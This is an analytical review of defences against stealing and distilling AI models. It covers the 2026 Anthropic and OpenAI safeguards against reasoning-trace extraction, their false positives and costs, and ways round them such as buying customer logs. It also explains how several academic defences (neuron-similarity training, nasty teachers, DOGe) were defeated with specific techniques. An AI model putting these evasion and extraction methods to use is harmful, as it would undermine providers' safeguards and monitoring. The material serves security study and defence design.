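Anthropic reported that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less data. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, specifies that the number of reasoning tokens they extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The figure does not count final answers or measure how good the resulting copies are. By this measure, the defence would look completely successful even if an attacker got no reasoning but kept collecting answers.

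The estimated fall in extraction also depends on Anthropic recognising extraction. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 million tokens a month and Anthropic detected all of it. If it now detects five million but misses another 15 million, it will report a fall of 95% when the real fall is 80%. This error is more likely after a new defence than before it, because the remaining attackers are those who have found a way around it. Anthropic called the evidence early, and its estimate of the remaining extraction ranges from a hundredth to a tenth of the old amount, which suggests considerable uncertainty.

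KultureGeek notes that the results are Anthropic's own measurements, not an independent audit, and that a fall on one platform doesn't show that attackers have given up or stayed away from other providers. A fall of this size is still plausible, because the check on earlier messages blocks a whole method of extraction, while a detector would only make it riskier. Attackers who relied on that method would therefore be strongly affected.

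Anthropic reports that the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and compares the classifier's robustness to that of the safeguards against helping to build biological weapons. If the rate is per request, a developer whose program makes 2,000 requests a day could have up to two blocked each day. Because extraction is rare, honest customers could still account for a large share of the blocked requests. The errors probably also fall unevenly, since requests from a teacher who wants every step of a proof, or from a researcher studying how models reason, are more likely to resemble an attacker's than requests to translate menus are.

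### OpenAI's account of November 2026

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a similar combination of defences. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning while still giving ordinary explanations. Classifiers check incoming requests and outgoing text, including the data a model passes to other programs, where reasoning could leak unnoticed. The interface ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the service drops the reasoning that followed.

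Investigators then look for campaigns across accounts. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and that the pace rose markedly over the summer. When OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts and shares identifying details with other providers.

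OpenAI tested the protections using six models as automated attackers, which adjusted their attempts to the system's responses. The average success rate for recovering reasoning the target had produced for an earlier prompt was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

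If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about two tries per success at a success rate of 54.0% and about 500 at 0.2%. Someone with thousands of accounts could easily make 500 tries, but about 499 of them would fail, leaving investigators plenty to find. Those failures are probably a better reason for confidence than the low success rate alone.

This test is stronger than most of those described earlier for query detectors because its attackers adapt. Its main limit is that OpenAI chose the attackers, the attacks and the definition of success. A team won't test for a weakness it doesn't know about, and outsiders exposed the gap that OpenAI closed in October. OpenAI also changed the model and its safeguards at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training, the classifiers or the interface. The attackers' low success rate also doesn't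 measure how often the same safeguards refuse honest requests.

### How much the hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI also studied how much a copy gains from training on the original model's reasoning. It trained two students from the same pretrained model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning. The other's contained what a customer normally sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools.

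After both students first trained by imitating the teacher's examples, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. After that, the student trained on the exact reasoning was ahead only with the most computation tested per answer. With less computation, the student trained on visible output did better.

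OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. Its study supports this for developers who only imitate the teacher model, or who can use a lot of computation per answer. For others, hiding the reasoning may make little difference. This was a single internal study of one subject area, and it measured only what the reasoning traces add to the visible output, which any customer can still collect.

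### Costs to honest developers

The check on returned reasoning breaks some legitimate software. Programs that run long tasks often alter the earlier conversation by replacing old messages with a summary to save space, inserting reminders, or changing the available tools partway through. Anthropic offers replacements for the common cases, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use them. Developers can have the reasoning removed instead, but they may then pay for significantly more output, and Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure. Switching between unlinked accounts during a task has a similar cost on the models that tie reasoning to an account.

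Some of these measures also burden people who have nothing to do with reasoning traces. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts most often used those routes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that, because Anthropic charges for blocked requests, an honest customer can pay for a mistake by the filter and receive nothing. At less than one request in a thousand, the sum will normally be trivial, but not for a customer whose ordinary work keeps triggering the filter.

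Hidden reasoning also makes models harder to supervise. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace faults in automated work. For example, the reasoning may be the first sign that a program is about to delete the wrong files. The objection is good, but it applies mainly to the older decision to hide the raw reasoning. The measures of late 2026 block unauthorised ways of getting that reasoning, and customers who relied on the summaries still have them.

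A customer can notice a blocked request and complain. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its interventions against distillation would be visible to the user, unlike a separate set of safeguards against using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic described these safeguards as making the model less effective, for instance by altering the prompt, and expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). As with adaptive misinformation, an honest customer caught by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

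The investigations also require providers to keep and examine records of customers' requests, which can conflict with promises to delete them.

### Buying conversations from legitimate customers

A competitor can avoid inspection by obtaining other people's conversations with the model. Businesses that use a language model usually log their requests and the answers, and a competitor that bought these logs would have training data without opening an account. Every query in the logs came from a customer with a genuine purpose, so even a perfect detector would have let it through.

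A company that makes 50,000 requests a day produces 13 million exchanges in 260 days, as many as Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. A proxy service could collect more varied exchanges by copying everything its customers send and receive. It is hard to know how common this is, because the provider sees nothing unusual.

Bought logs contain only what the original customers asked, so the buyer can't concentrate on a particular skill or follow up on the student model's mistakes. A year of an airline's customer-service conversations would do little to improve a model's programming. Logs also contain private and commercial information, which makes honest businesses reluctant to sell them.

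Restrictions on reasoning traces help here, although inspection doesn't. Any reasoning in the logs is encrypted, and on the models where Anthropic ties it to an account, the service discards it if a buyer sends it back from an unlinked account. Anthropic says this rule is partly meant to protect shared or leaked transcripts. The buyer still has the visible answers, which are much the same material that OpenAI's second student learned from. A provider can forbid customers to sell these answers, but to make them less useful for training, it has to change the model or alter the answers before sending them.

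## Training a network so that its neurons are hard to tell apart

A provider that changes the network itself doesn't have to judge its clients or read their queries. Kurian and Aysu (2025) describe what they call the first defence against cryptanalytic extraction in *Train to Defend*. The attack has to measure one neuron at a time, so they train the network to have neurons with similar weights. They expect these neurons to switch on and off together, so that an attacker measures only mixtures of them. Aysu calls this a "barrier of similarity" in NC State's news release, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*.

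The method defends only against attacks that calculate the weights. A protected network gives nearly the same answers as an ordinary one, so it should be about as easy to distil.

### A penalty for being different

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Kurian and Aysu add a penalty for differences between neurons in the same layer:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

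Here wᵢ is the list of neuron i's weights, and the sum runs over pairs of neurons. The printed formula includes only pairs of consecutive neurons, but the accompanying text describes a sum over all pairs. In the network broken by hand earlier, the two neurons had weights (2, 6) and (5, −1), so the penalty before multiplying by λ is (2 − 5)² + (6 + 1)² = 58. Changing the second neuron's weights to (2.2, 6.1) would reduce it to 0.05.

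The strength parameter λ sets how much accuracy the owner will risk to make the neurons more similar. The owner can also apply the penalty to only some pairs of neurons, such as 14 randomly chosen pairs out of the 28 in a layer of eight neurons.

Kurian and Aysu also suggest protecting only the first layer, because the attacker can't reach the later layers without recovering it. This reasoning is sound for attacks that work layer by layer, and protecting only the first layer leaves the training of the later layers unconstrained.

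The defence doesn't increase the computation needed to answer a query, because the protected network has the same size and structure as before and only its weights differ. To protect a network that is already in use, the owner has to retrain it.

### Two days without a result

The tests used thirteen combinations of network size, data and training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The networks were small and fully connected, with 784 inputs and a single output. Seven were trained to read MNIST digits and six were trained on random data. Kurian and Aysu ran the attack by Foerster and colleagues on ordinary versions of all thirteen, repeating each run with four seeds, and it succeeded in 14 minutes to 4 hours on average. When they retrained the networks with the penalty and gave the attack 48 hours, it failed on all of them.

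| Hidden layers (digit networks) | Time to extract, unprotected | Accuracy, unprotected | Change with the defence | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 neurons | 14 minutes | 70.3% | −0.32% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 of 16 | 23 minutes | 74.4% | +0.74% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 of 32 | 48 minutes | 86.4% | +0.83% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 of 64 | 1.8 hours | 91.4% | −0.37% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 of 64, other seed | 1.6 hours | 91.5% | −0.31% | 10⁻⁶ |
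| 3 of 16 | 46 minutes | 84.9% | +0.43% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 of 16 | 3.1 hours | 88.7% | −0.92% | 10⁻⁹ |

Accuracy changed by less than 1% in every case, and three of the seven networks improved. Each setting had only one protected network, so changes this small could easily be due to chance in training. The unprotected networks were also inaccurate for MNIST, where even simple networks usually classify well over 95% of digits correctly. A penalty that barely affects the accuracy of a weak network may do more harm to one that makes full use of its neurons.

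It is also unclear how much of each unprotected network the attack recovered. The results list the same 12,560 parameters for networks with two, three and eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, which is exactly the number in the first layer (784 × 16 weights and 16 biases). Signature recovery had stalled after three layers until Liu and colleagues extended it, so "extracted" in the eight-layer case probably means that the attack recovered only the first layer. The comparison between protected and unprotected networks is still fair if the attack had the same goal on both, but it covers only the first layer.

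Some of the λ values are surprisingly small. In a layer of 16 neurons, which has 120 pairs, λ = 10⁻⁹ would add only about 0.0001 to the loss even if the two neurons in every pair differed by 1 in each of their 784 weights. Yet the weights in one protected layer all lay between −0.2 and 0.2, compared with between −2.5 and 2.5 without the defence.

Part of the explanation may be that dozens of pixels near the edges of MNIST images are always black. The weights on those pixels don't affect the ordinary loss, so even a tiny penalty can make them similar across neurons, especially with a training method such as Adam, which enlarges its steps for weights with small gradients. If so, some of the similarity doesn't reduce accuracy because it is in weights that don't affect the network's output on honest clients' images.

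### Exact duplicates and near duplicates

Kurian and Aysu explain their idea on a network with two inputs and two neurons, the same shape as the earlier example:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + 6x₂) + 3·ReLU(5x₁ − x₂)

If two neurons have identical weights, any input that switches one also switches the other, so the change of slope at the crease contains both neurons' contributions. Kurian and Aysu conclude that the attacker gets an incorrect signature.

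That conclusion doesn't follow. If B has the same weights as A, (2, 6), then at the crease A changes the slope by (2, 6) and B by 3·(2, 6) = (6, 18), so the attacker measures (8, 24). The ratio is still 3, which is correct for both neurons. The whole network is 4·ReLU(2x₁ + 6x₂), and a single neuron with weights (8, 24) copies it exactly.

The same happens with any pair of identical neurons. If the rest of the network multiplies A's output by c₁ and B's by c₂, the measured change is (c₁ + c₂) times their shared weights, and the common factor doesn't affect the ratios. The only exception is when c₁ + c₂ = 0, because the two contributions then cancel and leave no crease. Adding more layers doesn't help, because each later neuron receives a weighted sum of two equal numbers, which one neuron could supply. An attacker who merges the duplicates gets a smaller network that computes the same function.

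Training produces near duplicates instead, so suppose B's weights are (2.2, 6.1). If A and B switch together, the slope changes by

(2, 6) + 3·(2.2, 6.1) = (8.6, 24.3).

The ratio is about 2.83, which is wrong for both neurons (A's is 3 and B's is about 2.77), so a joint switch would mislead the attacker here.

But A and B don't have to switch together. At (3, −1), A is exactly at its boundary, while B's total is 2.2·3 − 6.1 = 0.5, so B is still active. The shortest distance from this point to B's boundary is

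0.5 / √(2.2² + 6.1²) ≈ 0.077.

A shorter step in any direction crosses only A's boundary. Repeating the earlier measurement at (3, −1) with two step sizes gives:

| Step | Result along x₁ | Result along x₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 4.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

With steps of 0.1, as in the original example, B switches off during one of the steps along x₂, so the attacker gets the wrong ratio for A. Steps of 0.05 give the correct ratio. The defence would therefore defeat a program that always took steps of 0.1, but an attacker could get round it by halving the step.

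The gap between the two boundaries also grows with distance from the origin, because both are lines through it. At (30, −10), which is also on A's boundary, B's boundary is 0.77 away instead of 0.077. An attacker who can submit inputs that large can measure a gap ten times as wide.

A stronger penalty would bring the boundaries closer together, but it would also make a joint measurement more accurate. With B's weights at (2.002, 6.001), a hundred times closer to A's, the attacker needs steps shorter than about 0.0008 to separate the neurons. But the ratio from a joint switch is then 2.998, so the error falls from about 6% to 0.06%. Even that error could matter in a deep network, because errors grow from layer to layer. An attacker who receives precise answers can avoid it by taking shorter steps.

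### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Earlier studies stopped the attack after an arbitrary time, such as 36 hours, and counted the network as safe if the attack had not finished. Kurian and Aysu rightly considered this unsatisfactory and proposed a theoretical measure of security. They assume the attack succeeds at inputs between the boundaries of a pair of neurons, where one neuron is active and the other is not, and calculate what share of all possible inputs these make up.

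For neurons with weights (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and inputs that each range from l to u, their formula is

P = (|K| / 2) · (u² + l²) / (u − l)², where K = b₁/b₂ − a₁/a₂.

For the near duplicates, K = 2.2/6.1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.027. If the range is symmetric around zero, the second fraction is ½, so P is about 0.7%. For larger networks, Kurian and Aysu add up one |K| for each input except the last to get an upper limit on the probability. They use the most dissimilar pair in the layer because that pair should be the easiest to separate.

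The defence cut the estimate for the network with eight hidden layers from 0.74 to 0.0017, a factor of 435. In NC State's release, Aysu presents the framework as a way to estimate how robust a model is without running attacks for days.

A small P means that a random input is unlikely to land between the boundaries. It doesn't limit an attacker who chooses the inputs, as every cryptanalytic attacker does. Suppose the attacker holds x₂ at −1 and increases x₁ from 0 to 10. B switches on at about 2.77 and A at 3. The gap is 0.23 wide, so a random point on this line falls inside it about 2% of the time. But the attacker crosses both boundaries, and can stop at each one and take short steps around it. Making P smaller narrows the gap but doesn't hide either boundary.

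Even random queries would land between the boundaries many times during a large attack. The attack on the unprotected eight-layer network used about 5.65 million queries. If each had a 0.0017 chance of landing between the boundaries, about 9,600 of them would.

The formula is also incomplete because its derivation leaves out the neurons' biases. Suppose A's total is 2x₁ + 6x₂ and B's is 2x₁ + 6x₂ + 1. Their boundaries are parallel lines about 0.16 apart, so an attacker can separate them anywhere with a step shorter than that. Yet because the neurons' weights are the same, K and P are both zero, which should mean perfect protection.

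It can also give impossible values. For the original pair, (2, 6) and (5, −1), P is 1.33, because the formula includes area outside the range of allowed inputs. The fall from 0.74 to 0.0017 confirms that the neurons' weights became much more alike, but it does not mean that an attack is 435 times less likely to succeed.

Elsewhere in the paper, Kurian and Aysu make a much weaker theoretical claim. They accept that the attack still takes only polynomial time and a polynomial number of queries, and that the defence "does not improve the theoretical security". They expect the defence to help in practice by making the attacker search through more critical points for each neuron.

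### Why the original attack failed

The two-neuron example shows that similar neurons can be separable, but the attack still failed on all thirteen protected networks. Kurian and Aysu's description of the failure suggests why. The attack measures a signature at each critical point and sorts the signatures into groups, one for each neuron. It stops when it has as many groups as the layer has neurons. On protected networks it found too few groups, so it gathered more critical points and tried again until time ran out.

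That could happen because the measurements were mixtures, or because they were accurate and the program sorted them wrongly. In a preprint from November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested these possibilities separately, using the code and six of the digit networks that Kurian and Aysu had published. They ran the attack to find critical points in the first layer, then used the real weights to see which neurons switched nearby. An attacker couldn't do this, but it is a good way to learn what a defence does.

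They tried 1,571 directions around each critical point, which came to about 1.6 million tests at each step size. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, no test switched more than one first-layer neuron. At 0.0001, 15 tests did, all on the same network. At 0.001, about 16,000 did, or 1%.

The attack went wrong at the sorting step. To decide whether two measurements came from the same neuron, the program compared the ratios between their weights. In a layer with 784 inputs, it accepted a match if ten weights agreed, even if the other 774 were completely different. One of the ten could be the weight used as the reference for the ratios, which agrees automatically.

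This rule is sensible for ordinary networks. Measurements in deeper layers are often incomplete, so the program can't require every weight, and two unrelated neurons are very unlikely to match on ten ratios by chance. The penalty makes such matches common. If the weights for the always-black pixels do converge most easily, they alone could produce ten matches, although Wu and colleagues do not say which weights matched.

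The program then chained matches together, which made its errors worse. If it matched a measurement of neuron 1 with one of neuron 2, and another measurement of neuron 2 with one of neuron 3, it put all three neurons in the same group, even if neurons 1 and 3 had almost nothing in common. A single false match could therefore join two large groups that were otherwise correct.

Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares all the weights visible in both measurements. The new rule also checks the bias, because the weights alone can't distinguish neurons with parallel boundaries. They left the protected networks unchanged.

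| Hidden layers | False matches under the old rule | First-layer signatures recovered, old rule | First-layer signatures recovered, new rule | Critical points used, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 neurons | 83 | 0% | 100% | 27 |
| 2 of 16 | 337 | 0% | 100% | 52 |
| 2 of 32 | 12,338 | 0% | 100% | 97 |
| 2 of 64 | 50,074 | 0% | 100% | about 200 |
| 3 of 16 | not reported | 0% | 100% | 50 |
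| 8 of 16 | not reported | 0% | 100% | 56 |

The old rule made no false matches on ordinary versions of the four two-layer networks, but on the protected versions its false matches involved every neuron in the layer. With the new rule, the largest relative error in any recovered weight was about two parts in ten million, so the signatures did not pass merely because the test was lenient.

The new rule needed only about three or four critical points per neuron, contrary to Kurian and Aysu's expectation that the defence would force an attacker to search through many more. The extra searching they observed came from a program that kept collecting evidence but interpreted it incorrectly.

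The defence therefore wrongly assumes that two neurons with very similar weights must switch at the same inputs. The attacker can choose a step that crosses one neuron's boundary but not the other's. The penalty did make the neurons harder to tell apart, but only for a program that looked at a few weights at a time.

### What 48 hours of failure can show

A longer test would not have revealed the problem. The program could have run for 48 weeks and still put the neurons in the same group, because collecting more measurements gave it more opportunities for false matches. Running time is a useful measure of a defence when an attack makes steady progress, as in a search through possible keys, but a poor one when the program is stuck.

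The choice of λ adds to the problem. For each network, Kurian and Aysu report the value of λ that made it secure, meaning that the same attack failed. This can show that some value of λ stops the attack, but the attack was also used to choose that value. Testing with several seeds and network sizes doesn't fix this, since every run uses the same sorting rule.

An owner can find such mistakes much more easily than an attacker can, because the owner knows the weights. The owner can check whether short steps switch more than one neuron, whether the measured signatures are correct, and whether the program sorts them correctly. If only the sorting is wrong, the network's answers still contain the information, and another program may be able to use it.

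Research unrelated to this defence also suggests that sorting is a weak basis for a defence. To save work, *Geometric Critical Point Screening* (Duan and Tang, 2026) uses the positions of critical points to pick out those of the first layer before measuring most of the signatures. On a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, it recovered the first layer's signatures in 1.7% of the time and with 3.2% of the queries that existing methods needed. A defence that depends on one way of sorting signatures could fail simply because attackers switch to a faster one, though these results are not evidence about protected networks.

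Aysu anticipated that someone would get round the defence. In the 2025 release he described hacking and security as "engaged in a constant back and forth". Kurian was more confident in the same release, saying "We know this mechanism works". Wu and colleagues' preprint appeared about a year after the paper was presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. Kurian and Aysu do not appear to have replied to it publicly.

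### What the preprint leaves open

Wu and colleagues recovered only the first layer's signatures. They did not report recovering the neurons' signs or continuing to the later layers. Since the defence relies on stopping the attack at the first layer, recovering that layer's signatures removes the protection that Kurian and Aysu tested. But it doesn't show that the rest of the attack would work on all six networks. The eight-layer network might well have resisted further extraction for reasons unrelated to the defence, as deep networks often have.

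Kurian and Aysu also hoped that similarity would make signs harder to recover, and the two-neuron example gives some support to this. To find A's sign, the attacker moves in a direction that changes A's total but not B's. With the original weights, (2, 6) for A and (5, −1) for B, A's total changes in that direction at about 99% of its maximum rate. With B at (2.2, 6.1), it changes at only about a fortieth of that maximum, so the attacker has a much weaker signal. Foerster and colleagues could handle up to about ten uncertain signs in a layer by trying the combinations (1,024 for ten neurons). A protected layer with dozens of uncertain signs would be much harder unless the attacker found a better method.

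The preprint's other limits mostly come from the setting it shares with the original paper. The attacker knew the architecture, could send any input and received the network's full numerical output. The six networks had at most 64 neurons per layer and were all trained on digits, for which Kurian and Aysu used values of λ no higher than 10⁻⁶. They used 0.1, a value at least 100,000 times larger, for their wider networks trained on random data, and nobody has reported testing the new rule on those networks.

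A penalty that strong might push some neurons so close together that the attacker can't separate them with the available precision. But if they became exact duplicates, the attacker could merge them. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker can reuse one recovered signature for every neuron with identical weights and bias. When the grouping is uncertain, the attacker could try several groupings and check which resulting network matches the target. Extraction would then take more work, but they do not estimate how much more.

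The penalty might be more useful combined with rounded outputs, because rounding forces an attacker to take longer steps, which are more likely to switch several similar neurons at once. In the two-neuron example, an attacker who had to use steps of 0.1 at (3, −1) would get the wrong ratio, although one who could move to (30, −10) would have enough room again. The preprint excludes altered outputs, but its count of joint switches rises sharply between steps of 0.0001 and 0.001. A fair test of the combination would let the attacker choose the step size and the sorting rule, and include the loss to clients who need precise scores.

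## Other ways of changing a network to resist copying

A defence modifies the network if the protection is stored in the network itself, so that running it in the ordinary way produces the protected answers. Making neurons similar is one example, because the change stays in the file if another company hosts it, whereas the new host would have to agree to round the answers.

Owners can change a network's structure by adding neurons or layers, usually with little or no change to its answers. They can keep the structure and change only the weights, as in Train to Defend. They can also train the network to give answers that are still right but are poor training data for a copy.

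A change that leaves every answer the same can't hinder a client, who sees only the answers. It may still hinder someone who has the model file or can observe the hardware, and some defences against "model stealing" protect only against such people.

### Neurons that cancel each other

*MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) addresses the case where a thief already has the network's file and changes the weights slightly to hide where it came from. Ordinary networks tolerate such changes well, so the defence adds neurons that make the network break when anyone alters it.

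Their deceptive neurons come in pairs that cancel out. In the two-neuron network used earlier, the answer at (3, −1) was 48. The owner could add

50·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 100) − 50·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 100),

which contributes 5,100 − 5,100 = 0 at that point and zero everywhere else. If the thief raises the first 50 by 1%, the pair contributes 51 and the answer jumps to 99.

Such an obvious pair would be easy to delete, so the owner also splits neurons into several that share the original's work, and solves linear equations to find outgoing weights that look unrelated but preserve the network's answers. Szentannai and colleagues estimate that the time needed to find the fake neurons grows exponentially if the thief doesn't know how many there are.

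They tested this on a digit classifier with 98.4% accuracy and 96 hidden neurons. Random changes of 5% to the weights reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by at most 0.2%. The protected versions began to lose accuracy with changes of around one part in ten million, and changes of less than 1% reduced their accuracy to about 10%, which is no better than guessing. Rounding the weights to 16 bits to save memory would therefore probably ruin a protected network too. The largest version had 72 extra neurons, which increased the number of weights, and so roughly the computation per query, by about 85%.

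A thief can disguise a copied network by rescaling its neurons as well as by adding noise. Rescaling leaves the network's answers unchanged, and it causes no rounding error if it uses only doubling and halving, so the network's fragility doesn't protect against it.

The paper also reports resistance to distillation, but it tested this with copies trained to imitate the network's hidden layers, which a client never sees. A client who trains on the final answers gets the same training data from the protected network as from the original.

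*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) hides the network's architecture instead. An observer can work out how many layers a network has, and how large they are, from side channels, which are traces of a computation such as its timing or power use. NeurObfuscator rearranges the computation so that these traces look like those of a different network. It made one image classifier's architecture appear to differ by 44 layers from the real one, without changing the classifier's answers, and increased the response time by only 2%. However, an attacker can now recover a small network's architecture from its answers alone, which this method doesn't prevent.

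### Inserted layers

*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) describes a defence against copying by clients. It inserts small convolutional networks between the layers of the original. Each one passes on its inputs almost unchanged, but its ReLU neurons add creases to the output. An attacker looking for the creases made by the original neurons then has to distinguish them from the added ones.

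Chabanne and colleagues train the inserted network to return its input plus a fixed random pattern. They keep its biases at or near zero so that it can't produce the pattern by adding a constant. Its weights then have to distort the input slightly, which tilts the false creases so that they intersect the real ones. A network trained only to copy its input would be a poor decoy, because training could put the false creases almost on top of the real ones, or give the network large biases that keep all its neurons active and so push the false creases far away from any realistic input.

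The inserted network has four layers and handles 256 values. By a rough count, it adds 77,000 multiplications per query, which is very few for a modern image classifier. In ten of twelve settings on two digit classifiers, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points, and in the worst setting it fell by 2.5 points.

There is much less evidence that it stops extraction, because the three researchers didn't run an extraction attack. They took images altered to fool the original network and counted how many no longer fooled the protected one. With one inserted network, between 12% and 39% of the images no longer worked. This shows that the boundaries between classes moved, but retraining the classifier from a different random start would also move them, without making it any harder to extract.

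The attacker doesn't have to remove the false neurons either, because the protected network is itself a ReLU network, and a complete copy that includes them is just as accurate. The defence mainly adds depth, which is less of an obstacle now than it was in 2020.

Chabanne and colleagues also mention a version in which the server swaps the inserted networks between queries. This might work better against cryptanalytic extraction, since the attacker's measurements at nearby inputs would come from slightly different functions. But honest clients would get slightly different answers when they repeated a query, and the protection would depend on how the server runs the model as well as on the model file.

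### Ensembles that disagree on unusual inputs

In 2021, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi proposed a related defence that uses several complete networks. The owner trains them to agree on inputs like the training data and to disagree on unusual ones. A fixed rule based on the input selects the network that answers, so a repeated query gets the same answer. An attacker who sends unrelated photographs therefore gets labels from several networks that disagree, which makes it hard to train one copy to reproduce them. The owner has to store all the networks but runs only one per query.

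The weaknesses resemble those of adaptive misinformation. An attacker who has images like the training data gets consistent answers, while an honest client with unusual images may not.

The ensemble could also disrupt cryptanalytic extraction. If the rule spreads inputs evenly over five networks, the chance that the same network answers all five queries around a critical point is 1 in 625. An attacker might still sort the answers by network, because those from any one network lie on the same surface. If the rule sends similar inputs to the same network, the attacker mostly avoids this problem.

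### A teacher whose scores mislead

In distillation, the target is called the teacher and the copy the student. The teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes are useful because they show which classes resemble each other. If a classifier gives a picture of a cat the raw scores 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%, and a student can learn from them that the cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

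In *Undistillable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a "nasty teacher" to give false information of this kind. It might score the same picture 4 for cat, 0 for dog and 3.5 for truck, which gives probabilities of 62%, 1% and 37%. The top label, cat, is still right, but a student that imitates the probabilities learns that cats and trucks are nearly the same.

The owner first trains a normal network, then trains the nasty one to minimise

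cross-entropy with the correct label − ω · τ² · KL(nasty, normal).

The cross-entropy is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the predicted label correct. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the minus sign rewards the nasty teacher for differing from the normal one. The temperature τ divides the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities, which makes the smaller scores count for more. The weight ω was between 0.004 and 0.01 in the tests.

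Unlike prediction poisoning, a nasty teacher needs no extra calculation for each query. Ma and colleagues found that nasty teachers were between 0.02 and 2.6 percentage points less accurate than normal ones. Students distilled from them were 1.7 to 67.6 points less accurate than identical students trained without a teacher.

The largest of these figures is less useful to the owner than it looks. The students had the correct labels for all their training images and could have learned from those alone. An attacker whose student reaches only 3% accuracy will notice and stop using the teacher's scores, so the defence at best removes what the attacker would have gained from the teacher. An attacker without labels can train on just the nasty teacher's top label for each image, since these labels are nearly as accurate as a normal teacher's.

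### Good students from nasty teachers

Kundu and colleagues attacked the nasty teacher in 2021 by changing the student's architecture. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) kept the architecture and repaired the teacher's scores instead.

One of their methods uses a very high temperature. At τ = 50, the nasty scores in the cat example become 34% for cat, 32% for dog and 34% for truck, so the false peak almost disappears. Mixing these scores equally with the correct label gives 67%, 16% and 17%, so the student no longer learns that the picture is nearly a truck.

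The other method uses the owner's own training procedure to defeat the defence. The attacker trains a new network to be accurate but to differ from the nasty teacher, and may then train another to differ from the new one. The attacker then averages the scores of the whole series. Each network has its own false peaks, so averaging weakens them and leaves the similarities that the networks share.

The results below are for CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes, with a ResNet-18 network as the teacher.

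| Student | Labels only | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty, high temperature | Nasty, averaged series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 58.4% | 62.4% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.9% | 72.8% | 3.2% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.4% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 74.0% | 75.2% |

Both attacks recovered most of the benefit of a normal teacher, and one ShuffleNetV2 student did better than with the normal teacher. Kundu and colleagues' earlier attack had brought MobileNetV2 to 66.9%, still worse than using labels alone. The high-temperature method also works without correct labels, where it raised a ShuffleNetV2 student on CIFAR-100 from 64.4% to 74.2%.

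Jandial and colleagues suggest using a network from their series as a stronger nasty teacher. It lowered some students' accuracy by up to about ten points more, but their comparison used ordinary distillation, not their new attacks.

### Language models whose text teaches badly

Clients of a language model usually get only text, not scores, so falsifying the scores would have no effect on distillation. The owner has to change which words the model outputs.

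DOGe, short for Defensive Output Generation, does this by retraining only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, use small stand-in models to represent the attacker's student. They train the last layer to give correct answers while making its predictions differ from those of the stand-ins:

loss = ordinary loss − λ · m · average KL(teacher, stand-ins).

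Here m is 1 for tokens in the reasoning and 0 for those in the final answer, so the defence is meant to change the reasoning but not the answer. The printed formula has a plus sign, but the text describes maximising the difference. Training takes only 100 steps, and the finished model is no slower.

The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the students had about a billion parameters. The defensive training used only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

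| Test | Teacher | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH (harder problems) | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC (reasoning questions) | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The students lost far more than the teacher, including on subjects that the defensive training didn't cover. The baseline for this loss is unclear, because Li and colleagues define the comparison student once as a student distilled from the undefended teacher and once as a student not distilled at all. If the second definition is the right one, training on the protected text would leave the attacker worse off than doing nothing.

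λ also needs careful tuning. Setting it to a third of the default gave modest protection, while setting it to about three times the default reduced the performance of both teacher and student to near zero. An owner would have to find the usable range again for each model.

The defence can harm honest users in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In a typical success, the protected model's reasoning contains more expressions of doubt and redundant checks. In a failure that Li and colleagues describe as rare, it mixes languages and inserts meaningless words but still reaches the right answer. Either would make it harder to check an answer by reading the reasoning, and users who pay by the token would also pay for the extra text.

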